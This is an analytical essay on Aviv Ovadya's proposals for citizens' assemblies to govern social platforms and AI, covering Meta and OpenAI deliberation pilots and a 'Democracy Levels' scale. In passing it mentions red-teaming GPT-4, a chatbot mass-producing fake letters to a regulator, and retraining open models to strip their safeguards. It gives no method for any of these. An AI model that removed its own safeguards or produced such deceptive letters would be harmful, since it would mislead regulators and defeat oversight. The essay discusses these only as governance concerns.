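Ovadya's October 2021 Belfer Center paper, *Towards Platform Democracy*, had set out his proposal for deciding such questions. He wrote that elections for a "platform president" were unrealistic and that Facebook's earlier attempt to let users vote on its rules had drawn a negligible response. He proposed citizens' assemblies instead, using political advertising on Facebook in the United States as his example.

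1. Mark Zuckerberg gives an independent organisation a fixed sum and a question: which political advertisements should Facebook allow, and how may advertisers target them?
2. Before the assembly meets, Facebook commits itself. It can promise to carry out every recommendation that wins, say, over 70% of the vote, or to explain in detail why it has refused any that wins over 50%, or both.
3. The organisers invite all American users to enter a lottery for about 100 places. They may also invite people who don't use Facebook but whom the advertisements affect.
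4. The organisers balance the draw. If over-60s were 40% of the volunteers but 20% of the population (invented figures), they would get 20 of the 100 places. Members receive payment and, ideally, help with childcare, travel and internet access.
5. Members spend one to three weekends learning. Politicians, campaigners, academics and company staff argue for their preferred policies, and members can ask to hear from others. The public can watch these hearings.
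6. Members spend at least one more weekend deliberating. They draft and revise proposals in small private groups, with trained facilitators, and then vote on each one.
7. Facebook does what it promised in step 2. The whole process could take less than three months.

Balancing an assembly by age or region does not correct for differences between people who accept the invitation and people who decline. The Tyee (2026) describes how Fauzia Bajwa, a software developer in Montreal, joined the Canadian Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression. She received a letter, and her husband urged her to accept because she was always complaining about things. She was already reading books on politics and worrying about Facebook's tracking and the outrage on social media. An assembly of people like her could match the census and still be more critical of the platforms than the public is.

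Ovadya's evidence that ordinary people can do this work is fairly strong. Governments have used similar bodies on abortion in Ireland, nuclear power in South Korea and climate policy in France. He also quotes a 2019 *Science* article in which John Dryzek and colleagues conclude from research in several countries that well-organised deliberation can overcome polarisation and help people see through manipulation by elites.

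He has less support for his claim that an assembly would give a company a "people's mandate". Most users would not take part, so the claim depends on them identifying with members like themselves and following the hearings. Casey Newton's experience with Meta's Oversight Board, the expert panel that reviews its moderation decisions, suggests that many wouldn't notice. In June 2022, he wrote in Platformer's *To build trust, platforms should try a little democracy* that the board had just issued two rulings and that he couldn't find a single news story about either.

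Later that month Ovadya spoke to the Metagovernance Seminar, a series for people who study or run online communities. According to the abstract of his talk, *Towards Platform Democracy* (2022), one of his motivations was "self-determination" over whether to use ranking systems that bridge divides. He accepted in the May report that an assembly might choose another system. But he wanted platforms to make bridging the default until an assembly met, because he thought engagement-based ranking was no more justified as a starting point.

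### Why would a company give up power?

Ovadya usually answered that some decisions are a burden. In the seminar abstract, he calls them "hot potato issues", gives political advertising as the example, and says he had been working with large platforms to start pilots. If every policy will anger someone powerful, a chief executive may be glad to let the public choose. Newton, who would interview him on Hard Fork that December, agreed that low public trust was already hurting companies. He thought giving up control would be risky, but an assembly would probably cost much less than the $130 million Facebook had committed to the Oversight Board.

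He gave commercial reasons for bridging. A calmer platform might please advertisers and regulators, keep users for longer and need less moderation. Meta was paying one contractor over $500 million a year for moderation. He admitted that engagement might fall at first and that managers whose pay depends on it would resist. In the February post, he said pressure from governments or shareholders might be necessary. He and Wilhite also discussed company incentives on REROUTE.FM in August 2022. The show notes link to Engine No. 1, an activist investment firm, so they may well have discussed shareholder pressure too.

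The hot-potato argument is convincing for political advertising, but it works best where a company cares more about avoiding blame than about what is decided. Companies care more about ranking decisions, because ranking determines how long people stay and how many advertisements they see. Companies therefore have the least incentive to hand over the decision that Ovadya most wanted assemblies to make.

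A company might also agree for the wrong reasons. In *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* (2023), the legal scholar Paul Gowder discusses the Oversight Board and sees a benefit in outside bodies that shield executives from the political consequences of keeping their commitments. But he warns that the board may also protect them from pressure they ought to feel, and cites the concern that such "pre-emptive self-regulation" holds back proper regulation. A platform assembly could have the same effects, especially if the company chooses the question and promises only to explain its refusals.

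Ovadya replied to people who would prefer governments to act that governments often lack jurisdiction over speech and have their own elections to think about. He suggested involving them as stakeholders and letting an independent body such as the Oversight Board choose the questions. He also acknowledged that an assembly's proposals might sometimes conflict with the law, in which case the company could challenge the law, obey it or ignore it, as he said platforms already did. That might protect users in a dictatorship, but in a democracy it would let a company set 100 people chosen by lottery against a law passed by an elected parliament. He doesn't explain why the assembly should win.

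## What did he say about governing AI, and what was he asked?

Ovadya appeared on Hard Fork on 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release. According to the episode notes from The New York Times, the questions were what could go wrong with the chatbot, what could go right, and who should decide how it is built. The notes link to his platform democracy proposal, so he presumably answered the last question with citizens' assemblies. In the one remark HOLO published, he speaks of "terror" but also of "this whole new breed of democratic technologies", which could help govern "the very technologies that are causing the problems". According to HOLO's summary, he also thought language models could become "consensus engines", provided they engage the public instead of just mining it.

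This mixes two ideas, that the public should control AI and that AI could help the public deliberate. Either could succeed without the other. A company could obey an assembly that used no AI, or it could use a chatbot to run excellent discussions and then ignore the results.

### Access or control?

In February 2023, Ovadya complained to TechCrunch about how AI companies used the word "democratizing", which Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, applied to his company's open-source models. In the passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, Ovadya said it would be nice "to actually be using democratic processes" to find out what people want.

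In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the phrase, including wider use of AI and wider participation in developing it, and note that the goals sometimes conflict. Open release is probably the clearest case, because it widens access but can rule out public control later. Once a developer has published a model, anyone can keep a copy and retrain it to remove its safeguards, so the public can't decide to withdraw it.

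### Testing GPT-4

Ovadya was on the "red team" for GPT-4, the group of outsiders who tried to make the model do harm before OpenAI released it. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, from March 2023, he told Meghan McCarty Carino that this kind of testing mostly protects the system itself and does much less for public trust or for institutions that the system may damage.

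He also wanted "violet teaming". In computer security, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. A violet team would also defend the institutions the system affects. Suppose a red team finds that a chatbot can write thousands of convincing letters to a regulator from people who don't exist. The developer can try to make the chatbot refuse, and a violet team would also help the regulator cope with the letters.

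McCarty Carino suggested that there are limits to what developers can do about economic harm or threats to democracy. Ovadya called this "the core tension with any new technology" and proposed using AI to detect fraud and manipulation, with early access for people building such defences. He didn't mention that fraudsters could learn to evade these tools, though he had raised that objection to deepfake detectors in 2018. Early access would give defenders a head start, but probably not a lasting one.

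She then asked who should control the technology. Ovadya rejected both giving it to everyone and trusting companies to be responsible. He wanted a sample of the people affected, "so pretty much everyone on the planet", to decide where the limits should be. Marketplace acknowledged that this might sound "pie-in-the-sky" and reported his reply that the European Union and Meta had already tried similar processes. Those precedents show that such assemblies can meet, but not that one can govern a technology.

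### The full case

Ovadya made that larger argument in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, an October 2023 essay for the Journal of Democracy. He describes two bad futures. In one, a few companies or authoritarian states control extremely powerful AI. In the other, everyone has unrestricted access to it and somebody causes massive, irreversible harm.

Ovadya's proposal starts from the observation that every AI system has default values. Users may be able to adjust a chatbot, but somebody has to decide how it behaves when they don't, and what it refuses to do for anyone. Outside authoritarian states, unelected companies mostly make these decisions. Ovadya doesn't want to give governments all that power either, because political leaders have an incentive to use it to stay in office. A country also can't easily protect itself from a dangerous model released in another. He therefore wants a decision-maker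 that can represent people in many countries and keep up with the technology. He thinks a citizens' assembly could do this, because its organisers can in theory draw members from any population and ask them any question.

He suggests that a company such as OpenAI or Google, or several together, could convene an assembly every quarter to update the principles their models follow. He also suggests that the United Nations or a similar convener could use assemblies to seek global agreement on questions such as biosecurity.

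The first use is much more plausible than the second. A company can change its own model, but a worldwide ban on releasing certain models would need police, courts and inspectors, which only states have. Ovadya calls assemblies a "complement to more traditional geopolitical negotiations", so he doesn't claim they could replace treaties. But this leaves the hardest part to the governments whose slowness and self-interest were reasons for wanting assemblies.

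His hopes for China are another problem. He thinks it might take part, provided it controls how the proceedings are broadcast at home. But elsewhere in the essay he says the best assemblies earn legitimacy by letting the wider public watch people like themselves learn and change their minds. A government that controls the broadcast can keep the public from seeing this, or show only the parts it likes.

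### What Meta and OpenAI tried

According to Marketplace, Meta took Ovadya's advice and ran small assemblies in five countries about climate misinformation on Facebook. He had also set up a pilot with Twitter, but the company's sale in 2022 stalled it, and nearly everyone he had been working with lost their jobs.

Meta's next attempt was far bigger, with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussing bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's name for shared virtual worlds. Ovadya wrote about it for WIRED in July 2023, in an essay excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center in *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (2023). He called the process "ambitious" but put the word "democratic" in quotation marks, and in his Journal of Democracy essay he called it "far from perfect". He also reported that Meta had publicly committed to a similar process for generative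 AI.

Meta kept that promise in October 2023. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) reports 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The forum used Deliberative Polling, in which organisers survey a sample of the public, let participants question experts and talk to each other, and then survey them again. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants mostly rate proposals the organisers have prepared.

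Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, summarised the results in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). After deliberating, most participants thought it acceptable for chatbots to seem human and to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew. Opinion moved by as much as 20.5% on some questions. Broxmeyer takes this as a sign that people understood the trade-offs better, but it could also mean that the briefings or experts were persuasive. She writes that Meta's teams "have been reviewing these findings", but names no policy that changed. Meta staff told Democracy Technologies, a publication about digital participation, that they were still working out how to use such input but that "the commitment is very real". Meta held another forum in October 2024 about AI agents, including how they should provide "proactive, personalized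 experiences".

OpenAI began with research grants, and its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, with at least 500 participants per project. Ovadya disclosed in his essay that he advised the programme. The suggested questions were about how models should behave, such as when to give medical advice or whether to offer emotional support. OpenAI said that the experiments were not meant to be binding "(at least for now)" and that better methods mattered more than the specific answers.

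OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported mixed results from the teams. One team produced guidelines for chatbots that over 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccine information. But in each of its sessions, a few people strongly opposed any restriction on the chatbot's answers, and the majority outvoted them. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

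OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), the company reported that it had surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes to it where they didn't. But a survey of individuals is very different from an assembly, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

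### How much power changed hands?

Ovadya later developed a scale for this question. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) defines six "Democracy Levels", modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Its running example is a set of rules about how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

| Level | What the public process does | Example: rules on AI persuasion |
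|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the company | An assembly gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | The company adopts the assembly's rules unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules if they are feasible |
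| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition occurs | Each new model automatically triggers an assembly |
| 5 | Also controls when and how to hold such processes | Public bodies with checks on each other run the whole system |

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at level 1. They say Anthropic arguably moved from level 0 to level 1 with Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a chatbot. Anthropic used the principles to train a research model and later used one of them in training a model it released. OpenAI's survey seems to be level 1 too. In Ovadya's 2021 example, Facebook would promise to carry out popular recommendations, which would be level 3. None of these AI pilots gave the public as much power as he had originally proposed.

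Meta's Oversight Board was the only real case to score high. Its rulings on individual posts are at level 4 because they bind the company and happen regularly. But the board is a panel of experts that wasn't designed to represent the public, so Meta has given binding power to experts and an advisory role to ordinary people. The levels can't measure democracy by themselves, so Ovadya and colleagues add a separate checklist that covers, for example, whether participants are representative and well informed. They also warn that moving up the scale too soon could bind a company to a bad decision.

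Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta's AI laboratory, which makes a low rating for Meta more believable. Ovadya's foundation promotes the methods the paper assesses.

### Could an assembly do the job?

The 2023 press interviews left little room for debate. Ovadya and colleagues later wrote a list of objections and answered each one, which is useful, though answering your own objections is usually easier than answering a critic's.

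They accept that democratic processes can be very slow but deny that they have to be. In his essay, Ovadya suggests fixing the dates of assemblies in advance and choosing the exact question shortly before each one, which would save setup time. Meta's forum did not come close to the "speed of technological change" that he had asked for on Marketplace. It took place in October 2023, and Meta published the findings six months later, when its teams were still reviewing them. A standing assembly would presumably be quicker. For emergencies, the guidance accompanying the levels favours less public control, which seems right but leaves out some of the most important decisions.

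The reply to concerns about expertise is that ordinary people shouldn't make technical decisions, but that many decisions about AI are really about values. Whether a chatbot should discuss a politician's private life is one such decision. The reply is harder to apply to the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, which the paper itself gives as an example of a decision that might belong to the public. How much risk to accept is a question of values, but whether a given test measures that risk is a technical question, and an assembly can't answer the first sensibly if experts disagree about the second. Its members would depend heavily on whoever chose the experts.

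Scaling an assembly to the whole world raises a problem of representation as well as cost. In his essay, Ovadya gives 800 members as the upper end of the usual size. With eight billion people in the world, each member would represent ten million. A country of five million would have an expected 0.5 members, and a purely random draw would leave it with none about 61% of the time (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). The sample might still reflect world opinion quite well, but people are supposed to accept the result because they see members like themselves, and many countries would have no members.

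Ovadya hopes that AI can help large, multilingual groups deliberate by translating discussions, summarising evidence and suggesting compromises. Tools such as Polis and Remesh already help large groups find points of agreement. He admits that using AI to govern AI calls for caution but thinks it may be the only way to keep up. OpenAI's grant teams found that speech recognition worked poorly in several Filipino languages, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. A global assembly that relied on such tools could easily favour people who already liked the technology.

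AI can also leave out important parts of deliberation. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind research system, drafts statements that a group might agree on and revises them after criticism. Ovadya and colleagues note that its users never talk to each other directly, that it doesn't inform them about the subject, and that coordinated participants could skew the result. More broadly, Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, cite Ovadya's essay among work on improving democracy with AI and argue that this literature rests on strong, often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. Ovadya had partly anticipated this criticism in *Democracy as Approximation* (2024), where he calls every real democracy "an imperfect model of an unattainable ideal". That is a good reason not to demand perfection from an assembly, but it doesn't settle which ideal the assembly should approximate.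 Someone who thinks democracy is mainly about parties competing for power and voters removing them from office won't see better discussion as much of a substitute.

### Who controls the process?

A company that pays for an assembly usually chooses the question and can stop the process at any time. OpenAI acknowledged the danger of "participation washing", or involving the public for the sake of appearances, and the technology site VentureBeat asked in a headline whether the company's programme was more than PR. Meta's published findings don't remove the suspicion. Participants agreed that chatbots could be human-like and use past conversations, which is convenient for a company that makes chatbots. They may well have meant it, and their condition that users must know is a meaningful one, but a recommendation that cost the sponsor a lot of money would be a better test.

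Ovadya's main safeguard is "democracy-as-a-service", in which an outside organisation runs the assembly independently of the company. He also wants companies to set money aside in advance for processes that meet agreed criteria. Both measures would make the discussion harder to rig, but a company could still ask only harmless questions, and an outside organisation that wants to be hired again has a reason not to complain.

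Ovadya and colleagues give a more substantial answer to critics who would leave all this to governments. They agree that government action is "crucial" but say that companies are closer to the relevant information and can act sooner, and that governments could adopt the methods once industry has tested them. But a company can also abandon a process sooner. Ovadya's Twitter pilot was dropped after the company changed owners, and a legal requirement to hold it would at least have bound the new owner.

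### Back to the truth

Ovadya again talked about platform incentives when The Washington Post interviewed him in January 2024 about AI and that year's elections. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI is destabilizing 'the concept of truth itself' in 2024 election* (2024) quotes him as saying that, as long as the incentives favour "engagement-driven sensationalism" and conflict, that kind of content will surface, "whether deepfake or not".

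The last phrase was well judged. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites a News Literacy Project count of known misinformation about the 2024 American election, in which "cheap fakes", made without AI by simple editing or misleading captions, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were over 20 times more common than deepfakes. These figures suggest that a policy aimed only at AI would have missed most of the problem, though they don't prove that ranking spread the cheap fakes.

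Two years later, experts who spoke to The American Prospect (2026) advised voters to practise "good digital hygiene", especially where governments and technology companies fall short. This leaves the work to individuals, and Ovadya had argued in 2021 that they would fail at it. Meta and OpenAI have held public processes on AI, but these have done little to relieve individuals of that work, because the companies have mostly asked how chatbots should behave, not what a feed should reward.
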